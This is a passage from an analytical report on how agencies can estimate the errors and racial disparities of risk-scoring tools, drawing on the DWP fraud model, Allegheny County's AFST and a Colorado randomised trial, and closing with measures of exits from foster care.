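The most direct method is to review a random sample of unreferred cases. Suppose an agency leaves 10,000 cases unreferred in each of two groups and reviews 5 percent of them, or 500 per group. Each error the reviewers find represents an estimated 20 in the group. If they find 15 errors in group A and 9 in group B, the estimates are 300 and 180 missed cases.

Those estimates are rough, with 95 percent intervals of about 170 to 490 missed cases for group A and about 80 to 340 for group B. If staff had also made 700 correct referrals in each group, the estimated miss rates would be 30 percent and 20 percent, but chance alone could explain the difference. The ratio of the two groups' error rates is 1.67, with an interval from 0.74 to 3.8. If that ratio stayed the same, the agency would need about 2.6 times as many reviews for the interval to exclude 1, which could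 mean continuing the reviews for two and a half years.

Reviewing a larger share of the cases just below the cut-off, where errors are probably more common, makes better use of staff time. The agency then has to divide each error by the chance that its case was selected for review. Each one found counts as 5 where staff reviewed 20 percent of cases and as 50 where they reviewed 2 percent, so a single error among the cases that seemed safest can change the estimated total a lot.

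The method also assumes that reviewers judge claims correctly. Suppose 1 percent of low-risk claims are fraudulent and reviewers wrongly refuse 1 percent of honest claims. In 500 reviews they would find about five frauds and wrongly refuse about five honest claimants, so half of the apparent missed frauds would be reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers are harsher on one group, that group will seem to contain more missed fraud than it does.

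Reviewers may also look less carefully at a case they know was rated low-risk. The DWP mixes equal numbers of randomly chosen low-risk and high-risk advance requests and does not tell the employees who review them which is which. The department says it does this to guard against confirmation bias and to monitor false negatives.

The DWP uses the sample to support its claim that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection, but its description of the calculation must leave out a step. If half of the comparison sample is high-risk, the hit rate among high-risk requests can be at most twice the rate in the whole sample, even if staff refuse nothing from the low-risk half. The department presumably got 2.9 by weighting the two halves by their shares of all scored requests.

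If it did, the figure can also be used to estimate how much the model misses. A model that marks a share *p* of requests as high risk, with a hit rate 2.9 times the average, finds a share 2.9 × *p* of the requests that staff would refuse if they reviewed everything. The published age ratios imply that *p* is below about 6 percent, so the model would find at most about 17 percent of those requests and miss at least 83 percent. It misses so many partly because so few people are checked, and the DWP's other fraud controls may catch some of the rest. But the department has published no miss rate, overall or by group.

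In his December 2025 letter to MPs, Schofield wrote that the DWP had no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent advance requests. The department instead uses wider fraud statistics to estimate that this fraud amounts to between nothing and £60 million a year. A large enough control sample could narrow that range, so the existing one is presumably too small or does not cover all requests. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the department was testing another model to pick claims for review. That model would need its own control sample, because a sample of advance requests cannot show which ongoing claims a different model overlooks.

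### Using another body's records

Hospitals, schools and courts record what happens to children whether or not anyone investigated the family. An agency can use these records to compare injury rates by group among screened-out children, as researchers did with hospital records in the Colorado trial.

This assumes that the other body records harm equally well for every group. If poorer families use emergency rooms more because they have no regular doctor, their children's injuries will appear more often in hospital data. An investigation can also affect the records, for instance when a caseworker sends a child for a check-up. The agency also has to link two sets of records, which raises privacy questions, and wait for enough events, because serious injuries are rare. Such injuries are also a poor measure of neglect.

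### Comparing staff who refer many cases with staff who refer few

Comparing screeners' decisions can reveal errors without extra checks. Suppose a hotline assigns calls to screeners in turn, so that two of them get 1,000 similar reports each. One refers 600, and investigators find 90 children in danger. The other refers 400, and investigators find 75. The second screener has probably missed at least 15 children, a sixth of the number found through the first screener's referrals. The agency can repeat the calculation for each group.

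The same data can test a model. All 600 of the first screener's referrals have known outcomes, so analysts can drop the 200 the model scored lowest and count the endangered children among them. If there are 5 rather than 15, the first screener's judgment combined with the model's scores led to better choices than the second screener made.

One pair of screeners is not enough to show this reliably, since a difference of 15 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 12. Baron and colleagues used 162 screeners in Michigan. The method also needs screeners to make different decisions, and a default that everyone follows removes those differences. The method gives no information about children whom even the most cautious screener would not refer.

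*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) takes the opposite approach and learns from the cases on which staff agree. If nearly every screener would screen out a certain kind of report, the model treats such reports as safe. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this method in simulations where, as in hotline screening, the outcome was visible only after a screen-in. Combining staff agreement with observed outcomes gave the best results except in the situation where the method was expected to fail. The method is of limited use for checking fairness, since staff may agree because they share a bias.

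### Predicting what would happen without an investigation

An outcome may mislead even if the agency can see it for everyone, because an investigation can change it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, by Amanda Coston, Alan Mishler, Edward Kennedy and Alexandra Chouldechova, gives the example of a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without tutoring. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. The warnings about the tutored boys then look like false positives, so the model seems unfair to boys although every prediction was right.

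A counterfactual risk assessment predicts the outcome under one particular decision, such as not investigating. Coston and her colleagues chose a new report within six months as the outcome because they could observe it for every family, whereas they could observe removal from home only after an investigation. They trained the model only on screened-out reports, so it predicts what happens when nobody investigates.

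Testing the model only on screened-out reports would be misleading, since staff screen out safer families. The researchers estimated each family's chance of being screened out and gave more weight to screened-out families who resembled investigated ones. Suppose 100 families each have a 25 percent chance of being screened out and a predicted 40 percent risk of a new report. Staff screen out 25 of them, and 15 of those face a new report, 5 more than the model predicted. Each screened-out family represents four, so the 5 extra families count as 20, which raises the estimate from 40 to 60 percent. This "doubly robust" estimate is right if either the risk predictions or the estimated chances of being screened out are right.

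The method requires three assumptions. Investigating one family must not affect another family's outcome. Every kind of family must have had some chance of being screened out, which excludes reports that the law requires staff to investigate. The data must include everything that influenced both the decision and the risk. Nobody can test this assumption, and a screener who hears fear in a caller's voice may know something that isn't in the data. The researchers reduced the problem by including the screeners' ratings of risk and danger.

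The study applied the method to more than 30,000 calls in Allegheny County, with over 1,000 variables for each. In a standard evaluation, a conventional model trained on all the calls performed better than the counterfactual model, which appeared poorly calibrated by race. The corrected evaluation reversed both findings. The conventional model underestimated the risk of families whom an investigation had helped, while the counterfactual model was well calibrated for Black and white families.

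Coston and colleagues also checked both models against removals. If staff had screened in the half of calls that each model scored highest, the conventional model would have missed nearly 50 percent of the cases that ended in removal, and the counterfactual model would have missed 27 percent. This check partly measures how well each model agrees with staff.

The researchers proved that equal error rates in the observed data generally do not mean that error rates would be equal without an intervention. The two match only under conditions that probably fail when one group is more likely than another to be investigated at the same level of risk. In their experiments, adjusting a model to equalise the observed error rates could widen the gap in the error rates without intervention.

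### Filling in the missing outcomes

Another option is to predict the missing outcomes and calculate the fairness figures from the completed data. Lenders do this for rejected applicants under the name "reject inference". Valdrighi and colleagues worked out the error it introduces when the aim is to compare how common an outcome is in two groups:

apparent gap = true gap + *u*(A) × *e*(A) − *u*(B) × *e*(B)

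Here *u* is the share of a group that staff did not refer, and *e* is the average error of the predictions for those people. In the earlier example, *u* is 60 percent for group A and 80 percent for group B. If the predictions overstate the danger among A's unreferred children by 2 percentage points and understate it among B's by 3, two groups that do not actually differ will appear to differ by 3.6 points.

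The true gap is within a chosen tolerance if the apparent gap and the error term are each within half that tolerance. An agency doesn't know the error term because it doesn't know the outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people who were accepted at some point, giving more weight to those who resemble rejected applicants. This works only if everyone with some chance of rejection also had some chance of acceptance, so their algorithm is designed to accept some applicants whose outcomes are uncertain.

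Three simulations tested the algorithm, combining real data with simple rules for how people respond to decisions. The target was a gap of at most 0.05 between groups. In the loan simulation, algorithms that used data only on accepted applicants left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 in the share of creditworthy people who got loans. The new algorithm cut the gap to 0.03, but its reward was about 23 percent lower than that of an algorithm that only maximised reward. In the bail simulation, its gap in accuracy was 0.05, against 0.06 to 0.13 for the others. In a simulation of admission to an exam-preparation programme, it missed the target with a gap of 0.12. An algorithm that had access to every true outcome did no better, because students' starting positions mattered more than the admission decisions.

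### Giving a range instead of a single figure

An agency that doesn't want to rely on predictions can report the lowest and highest miss rates that its data allow. In the earlier example, anywhere from none to all of group A's 600 unreferred children could have been in danger, so the group's miss rate is between 0 and 91 percent. For group B it is between 0 and 95 percent. These ranges are correct but too wide to be useful.

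The bounds narrow if we assume that unreferred children are no more likely to be in danger than referred ones. Staff then missed at most 90 children in group A and 160 in group B, so the miss rates are at most 60 and 80 percent. The true rates, 40 and 60 percent, each lie within their group's range, but the ranges still overlap too much to show which group's children staff miss more often. Bounds are more useful when few outcomes are missing, as with removals in Michigan, where they left the estimated disparities largely intact.

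Wide bounds can still support a decision about a model. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a different rule would make fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in referral rates. They fill in each missing outcome in the way that most favours the current rule. If an alternative still does better, it does better whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to construct such a rule.

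Suppose the current rule refers every family with a certain kind of record. Each group has 100 such families, and staff investigated 80 of them and found a child in danger in 10. Even if all 20 uninvestigated families had a child in danger, the total would be 30 out of 100, so referring them all would cause 70 errors and referring none would cause 30. If such records are more common in the group with the higher referral rate, dropping the rule could also narrow the gap in referral rates.

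A child-protection agency should be careful with this result because the example counts a missed child and an unnecessary investigation as equally bad, and so recommends leaving alone families in which at least one in ten children is in danger. The proof covers outcomes with two values and measures fairness by equal referral rates. If no alternative passes the test, the data cannot rule out a set of outcomes under which nothing beats the current rule, but that rule may still be unfair. The October 2026 draft presents no application to real data.

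Liu and colleagues also give a method for exact estimates, but it assumes that, among people with the same recorded details, whether the outcome is visible is unrelated to what the outcome is. They warn that this can fail when staff use information from interviews or documents that is missing from the data. Randomising the decision would satisfy the assumption, provided every case had some chance of either decision, but this again means using random checks.

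### Who should bear the cost of a random check

A random review checks someone whom nobody had reason to suspect. For an advance request, the burden may be modest if the one-day median delay that the DWP reports for honest claimants is typical. But some claimants wait longer, and a reviewer may refuse an honest request that the department would otherwise have paid.

An investigation by child-protection staff is intrusive, since it can involve a home visit and weeks of uncertainty for a family. Instead of investigating a random sample of screened-out reports, a county could give the sample to a second screener who does not know the first decision, and investigate only the reports that the second screener would refer. No family would then be investigated only because its report was sampled. The county would get a minimum count of missed children, because it would not find those whom both screeners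 overlooked.

Estimating errors equally precisely for every group means checking people in small groups more often. Reviewing 500 unreferred cases covers 5 percent of a group with 10,000 such cases but half of a group with 1,000, which is ten times the rate. It would be better to accept wider confidence intervals for small groups or to pool several years of data.

Randomly deciding not to investigate is harder to justify. It would show what happens to families without an investigation, but *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) points out that child-protection staff must screen in a call whenever a child is in danger of abuse or neglect. A county could not skip such a case to improve its data. A lottery might be defensible among borderline reports when there are too few investigators to visit every family, because some families would go without a visit anyway. Its results would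 apply only to borderline cases, so the county would learn little about the children at highest risk.

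## Did the tool widen or narrow the gap?

In the three years after Allegheny County introduced the AFST, staff screened in neglect reports about Black children roughly 7.6 percentage points more often than those about white children. The tool's effect on the disparity is the difference between this gap and the one that would have existed if the same staff had handled the same reports without a score. Researchers have to estimate that second gap because nobody can observe it.

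A gap can remain wide even after a tool has narrowed it. The gap was 10.9 points before the AFST, so a county that saw a gap of 7.6 points, blamed the tool and withdrew it might bring back the wider gap. A tool may also have widened a gap that is still small.

### Four ways to estimate the effect

A before-and-after comparison measures how a group's referral rate changed after the tool's launch. Suppose staff screened in 50 percent of reports about Black children before the launch and 46 percent afterwards. The 4-point fall is the tool's effect only if nothing else changed in the meantime, but other things usually change too, such as the law, staffing levels or the mix of callers.

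Difference-in-differences subtracts a second group's change from the first group's. If the rate for white children fell from 40 to 39 percent over the same period, the gap narrowed by 3 points. A staff shortage that lowered both rates equally would not affect this result. Because staff use the tool for both groups, the 3 points measure its effect on the gap, not on either group's chance of an investigation. The method assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the tool.

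Comparing the average gap before and after the launch can mislead if the gap was already shrinking. Suppose it fell steadily from 12 points to 7 over the 20 months before the launch, then stayed at 7 for the next 20. The average fell from 9.5 points to 7, so the tool seems to have narrowed the gap by 2.5 points. But if the earlier trend would have continued without the tool, the gap would have averaged 4.5 points after the launch, so the tool widened it by 2.5. An interrupted time series accounts for the earlier trend by fitting a line to the months before the launch and measuring any jump or change of slope at the launch. It assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed abruptly at about the same time.

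A third comparison group helps when something other than the tool may be changing the gap. Abuse reports can serve as that group because staff must investigate all of them, so the AFST should not affect what happens to those families. Suppose the racial gap in removals narrows from 4 points to 2 after neglect reports, and from 3 to 2 after abuse reports. A county-wide effort to keep Black families together could explain 1 point of narrowing in both, which leaves 1 point of the narrowing after neglect reports to attribute to the tool. This method, called triple differences, assumes that everything else would have changed the gap by the same amount for both kinds of report. A rule change that applies only to neglect reports would violate that assumption.

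Randomised access needs no assumption about trends, because chance decides which families' scores staff can see. It can still understate the tool's effect if staff learn from the scores they see and apply the lesson to other families. The unit of randomisation also matters. Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a trial at another agency in which chance decided which team could see scores on which day. Grimon and Mills point out that each new report gave a family another chance of being scored, so families reported repeatedly were more likely to join the scored group.

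### The county's two evaluations

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children in neglect reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the first four months of the tool's use because during that period the software gave a score only if a child on the report already had county records.

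The screen-in rate fell from 53.1 to 50.3 percent for Black children and from 43.7 to 42.9 percent for white children, so the gap narrowed from 9.4 points to 7.4. But screen-in rates had already been falling before the launch, and faster for Black children. Afterwards the decline largely stopped, most noticeably for Black children. If the earlier trends had continued, the gap might have narrowed further without the tool. A 19-month trend is a weak basis for projecting the next 18 months, though, and the evaluators concluded only that there were no large or consistent racial differences in the tool's effects.

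Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found a clearer racial difference in accuracy. They counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. The accurate share rose from 39.3 to 46.4 percent for white children, but only from 47.3 to 47.5 percent for Black children. In the time series, accuracy for Black children rose by about 8 percentage points at the launch and then fell by about 0.6 points a month. They estimated that staff accurately screened in about 24 more children each month, almost all of them white.

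The 2019 evaluation had no comparison group, and the county changed other practices when it brought the tool into full use. Until then, staff had to visit the home if a report listed a child under seven, unless they were already going to screen the report in. The county lowered that age to under four and added visits for families with four or more reports in two years and no investigation. It also gave call screeners a larger role in recommending decisions. The evaluation's interrupted time series cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of these other changes.

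For their second evaluation, in 2023, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the same period before the tool with the period starting in late October 2019, when a newer version of the model and the wider low-risk default were in use. They added abuse reports as a comparison group.

| Percent of children screened in | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 evaluation, before the tool | 43.7 | 53.1 | 9.4 |
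| 2019 evaluation, with the tool | 42.9 | 50.3 | 7.4 |
| 2023 evaluation, unadjusted, before | 42.2 | 48.9 | 6.7 |
| 2023 evaluation, unadjusted, with the tool | 43.2 | 56.6 | 13.5 |
| 2023 evaluation, adjusted, before | 44.1 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| 2023 evaluation, adjusted, with the tool | 47.1 | 50.5 | 3.4 |

In the 2023 evaluation, the gap doubled in the raw figures but narrowed by about a third after adjustment for children's ages, their past reports, the pandemic and, most importantly, their risk score category. The adjusted figures therefore suggest that staff treated Black and white children in the same score category more alike, while the raw figures show what happened to all the children in the reports.

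The tool can narrow the score-adjusted gap while widening the raw one. Between the two periods, the screen-in rate rose from 51 to 82 percent for children in the high-risk default category and fell from 31 to 19 percent for those in the low-risk default category. Decisions followed the score more closely, and Black children tend to have higher scores. In the ACLU's audit, 33 percent of Black households fell under the high-risk default, compared with 20 percent of others. Multiplying the 31-point rise by that 13-point difference gives about 4 points, out of a 6.7-point widening in the raw gap. The calculation is rough, because the audit used older data and counted households rather than children. But it shows that adjusting for the score removes part of the tool's own effect from the estimate.

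Other changes may account for the rest. The 2019 rule on families with open cases applied only in the later period, and the share of children in reports about such families rose from 12.8 to 15.1 percent. The pandemic closed schools five months into the later period. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes around it, or know what would have happened without the pandemic.

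The two evaluations also report different gaps for the same months before the tool, 9.4 points in one and 6.7 in the other. The 2023 evaluation groups reports made within 14 days of each other into one episode, but over 95 percent of episodes contained a single report, so grouping probably explains only part of the difference. The 2.7-point difference is larger than the narrowing found in either evaluation. An agency that changes its method should recalculate its old figures with the new one.

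The comparison with abuse reports doesn't settle whether the tool had an effect. Removals within 180 days of a screened-in neglect report fell by 2.7 points, and removals after an abuse report fell by 1.5 points. The extra fall of 1.2 points for neglect reports might be due to the tool. But in proportion, both fell by a third, which leaves no extra fall to attribute to the tool. Triple differences give different answers on the two scales whenever the groups start from different rates.

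Whether the racial gap narrowed or widened depends on how it is measured. After neglect reports were screened out, the rate of removal from home within 180 days fell from 3.30 to 1.55 percent for Black children and from 1.77 to 0.49 percent for white children. The difference between the two rates narrowed from 1.5 to 1.1 percentage points, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 1.9 to 3.2.

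Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found no change in disparities from the period before deployment. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) reached much the same conclusion, and in the corrected data of Stapleton and colleagues the gap narrowed only from 7.8 points to 7.1. These results do not rule out a modest effect. Suppose an agency receives 5,000 reports before a launch and 5,000 after it, each set split evenly between the two groups, and screens in about half. The margin of error on the change in the gap is then about 3.9 points, so the agency could easily miss a real narrowing of 3 points.

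### Ten years of neglect reports

Rittenhouse and colleagues had a longer record, with 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They stopped there so that they could follow every report for six months before the pandemic, and they left out families with open cases. Their simplest regression gives the change in the screen-in rate, in percentage points, relative to reports about white children before the tool:

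10.9 × *Black* − 0.7 × *After* − 3.3 × *Black* × *After*

*Black* is 1 if the report lists a Black child and 0 if it lists white children but no Black ones, and *After* is 1 once the tool was in use. The gap was originally 10.9 points and narrowed by 3.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9 to 4.8. When the researchers accounted for the allegation, the caller, the children's number and ages, and the risk score, the original gap was 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1.

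The gap narrowed most among reports scoring 18 to 20, where it had been 9.2 points and shrank by 6.0. Most of these reports now came with a default to investigate. The researchers scored every report with a later version of the model to make the years comparable, so this band includes a few reports that had not triggered the default at the time.

Those averages don't show that the overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived, then rebounded over the following years. The reduction lasted among the highest-scoring reports, so the rebound must have come from lower-scoring reports, where staff usually had no default to follow, or from a change in how scores were distributed between the groups. An evaluator who stopped after a year would have overestimated the lasting effect, which is a good reason to keep tracking the gap. None of the Allegheny evaluations covers decisions made after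 March 2021.

The estimate relies on the gap having no trend of its own before the launch. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend, although the quarterly figures were noisy. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in screening. But the 2019 evaluation lists several changes that came with the launch, including the lower age for home visits. A change that affected all families equally would cancel out, but reports about Black children tend to list more young children, so a rule about children aged four to six could have affected the groups differently. The abuse reports cannot correct for this because staff investigate all of them anyway.

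The removal gap narrowed too. From 2015 until the tool was introduced, neglect reports about Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely than those about white children to lead to removal within three months. With abuse reports as the third comparison group, the tool cut that gap by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. This result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent interval runs from a cut of about 3.5 points to essentially no change. A simpler comparison of neglect reports alone gave a more precise estimate, a cut of 1.9 points. Investigators never see the score, so any effect on removals has to come from a change in which families they visit.

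Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated the unwarranted disparity, which compares children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They could calculate only a range because Allegheny does not seem to assign reports to screeners at random. The disparity was between 8.8 and 10.5 points before the tool (the paper also gives the upper figure as 10.4) and between 6.2 and 7.2 points after it. It therefore fell by between 1.6 and 4.3 points, depending on where the true values lie in those ranges, but remained large.

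The researchers use foster care placement within six months, if the child stays at home, as a proxy for maltreatment. The AFST predicts removals, so it could look fairer by this measure than by one based on injuries. They chose placement because the tool does not directly influence it, and they report similar results when they use new investigations instead.

The racial gap in screen-in rates also varied much less from screener to screener after the launch, among the 29 screeners with at least 20 reports in each period. The 2019 evaluation had found no significant change in consistency among 11 screeners with at least 350 reports each. A gap calculated from 20 reports is mostly noise, so if the 29 screeners each handled more reports after the launch, that alone would explain some of the reduction.

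Two of the authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, built the AFST under contract to the county. They disclose this, as well as their continuing work with the county on other projects and their interests in a data analytics consulting company. Other researchers can apply to the county for the same data, so an outside team could test the results.

### When more white families are investigated

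A gap can close without benefiting the group that had the higher rate. If staff investigate 50 percent of reports about Black families and 40 percent of those about white families, they can equalise the rates by raising the white rate to 50 percent. Black families would face as many investigations as before, so critics can reasonably object to counting the change as progress.

The objection applies to some of the Allegheny figures. In the raw data of Rittenhouse and colleagues, the screen-in rate fell by 0.7 points for reports about white children and 4.0 points for reports about Black children, so nearly all the narrowing came from fewer investigations of Black families. But in the highest score band, the rate rose for white families and changed by 6.0 points less for Black families. In the adjusted figures of the 2023 evaluation, the rate rose by 3.0 points for white children and 1.4 points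 for Black children, which is the pattern critics describe.

The researchers reply that the AFST brought more high-risk reports about white children into the pool of investigations. They infer this from false negatives, the screened-out reports followed by foster care, which fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. False positives also fell for both groups, by 4 percent when judged by removals and by 18 percent when judged by substantiated allegations.

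The evidence on missed children is weaker than it looks from the percentage declines. False negatives fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports about white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of reports about Black children. These drops of 0.33 and 0.32 percentage points both amount to about three fewer missed children per thousand reports. The percentage decline is larger for white children because their starting rate was lower.

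Removals also became rarer after abuse reports, where the tool had no role. The paper's figures imply that the share of these reports followed by a removal within six months fell from 5.8 to 4.3 percent for white children and from 10.7 to 8.6 percent for Black children. These declines of about 25 and 20 percent are at least as large as the declines in false negatives. If the county was removing fewer children generally, fewer screened-out children would have entered care even without the AFST. The researchers could not measure false negatives for abuse reports, because staff never screen them out.

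Whether the added investigations were worthwhile also depends on how much an investigation burdens a family. Among the highest-scoring reports, missed removals fell, but investigations that did not lead to a removal increased. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that catching severe cases outweighs the extra visits, and that a visit may bring services even if the child stays at home. It is unknown how many families were visited and gained nothing. An agency should publish each group's rate next to the gap, so that readers can see which group's rate changed.

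### The randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided the problem of other changes by randomising which families' scores staff could see from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomised whole households, identified through the mother, and a family kept its assignment if it was reported again. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers discussed new reports each weekday morning and opened the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

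The trial measured harm with state hospital records, which the agency does not control. An index of six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score (*p* = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21 percent lower, a drop of 0.034 per child from an average of 0.166, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (*p* = 0.068). The trial's published plan listed the six outcomes but not how to combine them, and a plain count of separate visits gives *p* = 0.10. The trial was too small to show much about removals, since it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15 percent change.

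Staff investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not they had the score. But the children they screened out with the score later had slightly less hospital-recorded harm than those they screened out without it, which suggests that the score helped staff decide which children not to investigate. The researchers found no sign that the score affected decisions about families without one, though their estimates were imprecise.

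The findings on race are much less certain because only 170 of the children, about 4 percent, were Black. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-median risk scores 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, but with it the rates were about the same. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, perhaps ten families, so one family with three children would move the group's rate by 13 points. Across all Black children, access to the score cut the screen-in rate by an estimated 13 points, but that estimate is also imprecise.

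Access also roughly halved the gaps in hospital-recorded harm by race, ethnicity, sex and family income, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers traced to an error in how a software command handled their variables. Grimon and Mills argue that the estimates are still informative if one starts by assuming that the tool was as likely to widen a gap as to narrow it. On that basis, they can mostly rule out that it widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex and income, but they advise more caution about Black children.

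The trial could not have a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. The researchers simulated one using the families whose scores staff could not see. They ranked the children by score and assumed the county would investigate the top 30 percent, the share that teams investigated. For children whom teams had investigated but the algorithm would have skipped, they assumed that skipping would have done no harm. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. Even under these generous assumptions, the algorithm alone did no better than teams using the score, and the difference was within the margin of error.

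Estimating who would have been investigated required fewer assumptions. Using the algorithm alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams did. Teams with the score had smaller gaps than the algorithm alone by race, ethnicity, sex and income, though some of these estimates are imprecise. This fits evidence from Pittsburgh, where Cheng and colleagues found a smaller racial gap in staff decisions than the tool alone would have produced.

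Vaithianathan's research centre developed the Colorado tool and supplied the scores and random assignments. She and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that the trial belongs to. Neither is an author of the paper, and the hospital outcomes came from an independent source.

### Why the estimates differ

The Allegheny estimates cover different years. The 2019 evaluation ends in May 2018, when staff still often overrode the high-risk recommendation. The 2023 evaluation begins in October 2019, when they followed it four times in five. The tool could have narrowed the raw gap while staff often overrode it and widened the gap once they usually followed it, but the evaluations do not test this, and the pandemic is another possible explanation. The baseline also matters. Rittenhouse and colleagues start in 2010, whereas the county's evaluators start their comparison in 2015, after Pennsylvania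 had broadened its definition of child abuse and the list of people who must report it.

The studies also define the groups differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues count each report once and give it a single race. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince count each child under the child's own recorded race, which gives large families more weight and can put two siblings in different groups. Those records changed over time in the 2019 evaluation, where the share of children recorded as "other" or undetermined race fell from 12.3 to 7.1 percent and the Black share rose from 46.7 to 51.0 percent. Some children in the later groups might have been in neither group under the earlier recording. The Colorado trial compares Black children with all others.

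The largest difference between the two counties is the default rule. The lasting reduction was among the highest-scoring reports in Allegheny, which has a default, but among low-scoring children in the Colorado county, which had none. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a tool without a default may affect disparities differently.

Grimon and Mills tested whether investigating by default at a score of 20 would have helped in Colorado. Children whom teams screened out despite that score later had hospital-recorded harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and about 0.1 above when they could (*p* = 0.070 for the difference). A mandatory investigation at that score might therefore have protected children whose teams had no access to the tool, but it would have added little for teams that already used it.

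## What can exits from care and other long-run outcomes show?

The main measures in the Allegheny and Colorado evaluations stop at a removal from home or a hospital visit. But a removal begins a stay in foster care that may last three days or ten years. Suppose staff refer 45 percent of reports about each of two groups, and judges then remove the same share of each group's children. The referral disparity is zero, but the two groups still fare very differently if most children in one go home within six months while many in the other wait three years for an adoption or turn 18 in care.

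### Which exits count as good

In the year to September 2025, 169,927 children left foster care in the United States, according to *The AFCARS Dashboard*, the Children's Bureau's release of federal foster-care data. Of these, 46 percent returned home, 26 percent were adopted, 10 percent went to a guardian and 6 percent went to live with a relative. Another 9 percent reached adulthood in care, recorded as "emancipation". The rest ran away, died, moved to another agency's care or have no recorded reason for leaving.

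Federal measures count the first four of these as *permanency*, because the child leaves to live with a family, but do not count reaching adulthood in care. *Almost Half of U.S. Children Who Exited Foster Care in 2024*, from the research organisation Child Trends, calls adoption and guardianship positive outcomes but gives priority to a safe return home, which preserves the parents' right to raise their child and the child's ties to siblings and community. A single permanency rate does not distinguish between these outcomes. If 80 percent of children in each of two groups reach permanency, but those in one group mostly go home and those in the other are mostly adopted by strangers, many more parents in the second group have lost their children for good.

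The speed of exits is just as easy to misread, because an agency can shorten stays by sending children home before it is safe. Let *E* be the share of entrants who leave within a year and *R* the share of those leavers who return within the following year. The share with a lasting exit is then *E* × (1 − *R*). If 50 percent of group A leave within a year and 20 percent of them return, 40 percent have a lasting exit. If 44 percent of group B leave within a year and 5 percent of them return, about 42 percent do, so group B does slightly better even though fewer of its children leave within a year.

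Fast exits do not always bring more re-entries. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees state child-protection systems, publishes exit and re-entry rates for each state. The figures below come from its *CFSR Round 4 Statewide Data Indicators Workbook* (2026), which adjusts them for children's ages and some other factors.

| State | Permanency within 12 months of entry | Re-entry within 12 months of exit |
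|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 52.9% | 4.8% |
| Colorado | 53.1% | 8.6% |
| Texas | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| Illinois | 14.3% | 5.1% |

Children leave care equally fast in Idaho and Colorado, but those in Colorado re-enter nearly twice as often. Illinois is by far the slowest of the four, but its re-entry rate is no lower than Idaho's. The re-entry rate includes exits after long stays and leaves out adoptions, so the two columns cover different children and one cannot simply multiply them as in the formula.

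Very short stays also raise doubts about whether the removals were needed. NCCPR (2018), an advocacy group that argues that agencies remove too many children, pointed out that average stays in Minnesota and New Mexico were remarkably short. In Minnesota, nearly 14 percent of removed children went back within a month, more than half of those within five days. In New Mexico, over 35 percent left within a month. NCCPR concludes that the agency almost certainly should never have removed these Minnesota children. That is too strong for every case, since a child may also have nowhere to go while a parent is briefly in hospital or jail. Still, if one group has many more stays of a few days than another, the agency should review the removals.

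A low re-entry rate can also mislead, because a group that is reported less often will tend to have fewer re-entries, just as it has fewer recorded cases of missed children. The official exit date can also be later than the date a child went home. Of the children who left care in 2025, 19 percent were already living at home when their stay officially ended. ACF's *CFSR 4 Statewide Data Indicators Data Dictionary* (2022) partly corrects for this by excluding any time beyond 30 days that a child spends on a trial visit home before returning there for good. Without such a rule, a slow court could make one county's children appear to wait months longer to go home than they did.

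### Whom to count

*What is longitudinal data, and why do we need it?*, from the University of Chicago research centre Chapin Hall, uses an imaginary system of 15 children to show that the average length of stay depends on which children are counted. The two who left in 2009 had stayed an average of 8.5 months, while the six in care on 1 December 2009 had already been there for an average of 29 months. Over the years, the average stay seemed to be falling among the leavers and rising among the children in care.

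Children who leave care in a given year are an *exit cohort*. Chapin Hall warns that an exit cohort over-represents short stays, while a count on a single day over-represents long ones. It recommends following an *entry cohort* over time, which is every child who enters care in a given period. The denominator then includes children who never leave.

The bias in exit cohorts is worst when a tool is new. Suppose a county studies the children who entered and left care in the 18 months after it launched a model. None of them can have stayed longer than 18 months, so their average stay will look short regardless of how the model performs. If the county compares them with everyone who left in the year before the launch, including children who had been in care for five years, the tool will appear to have sped up exits.

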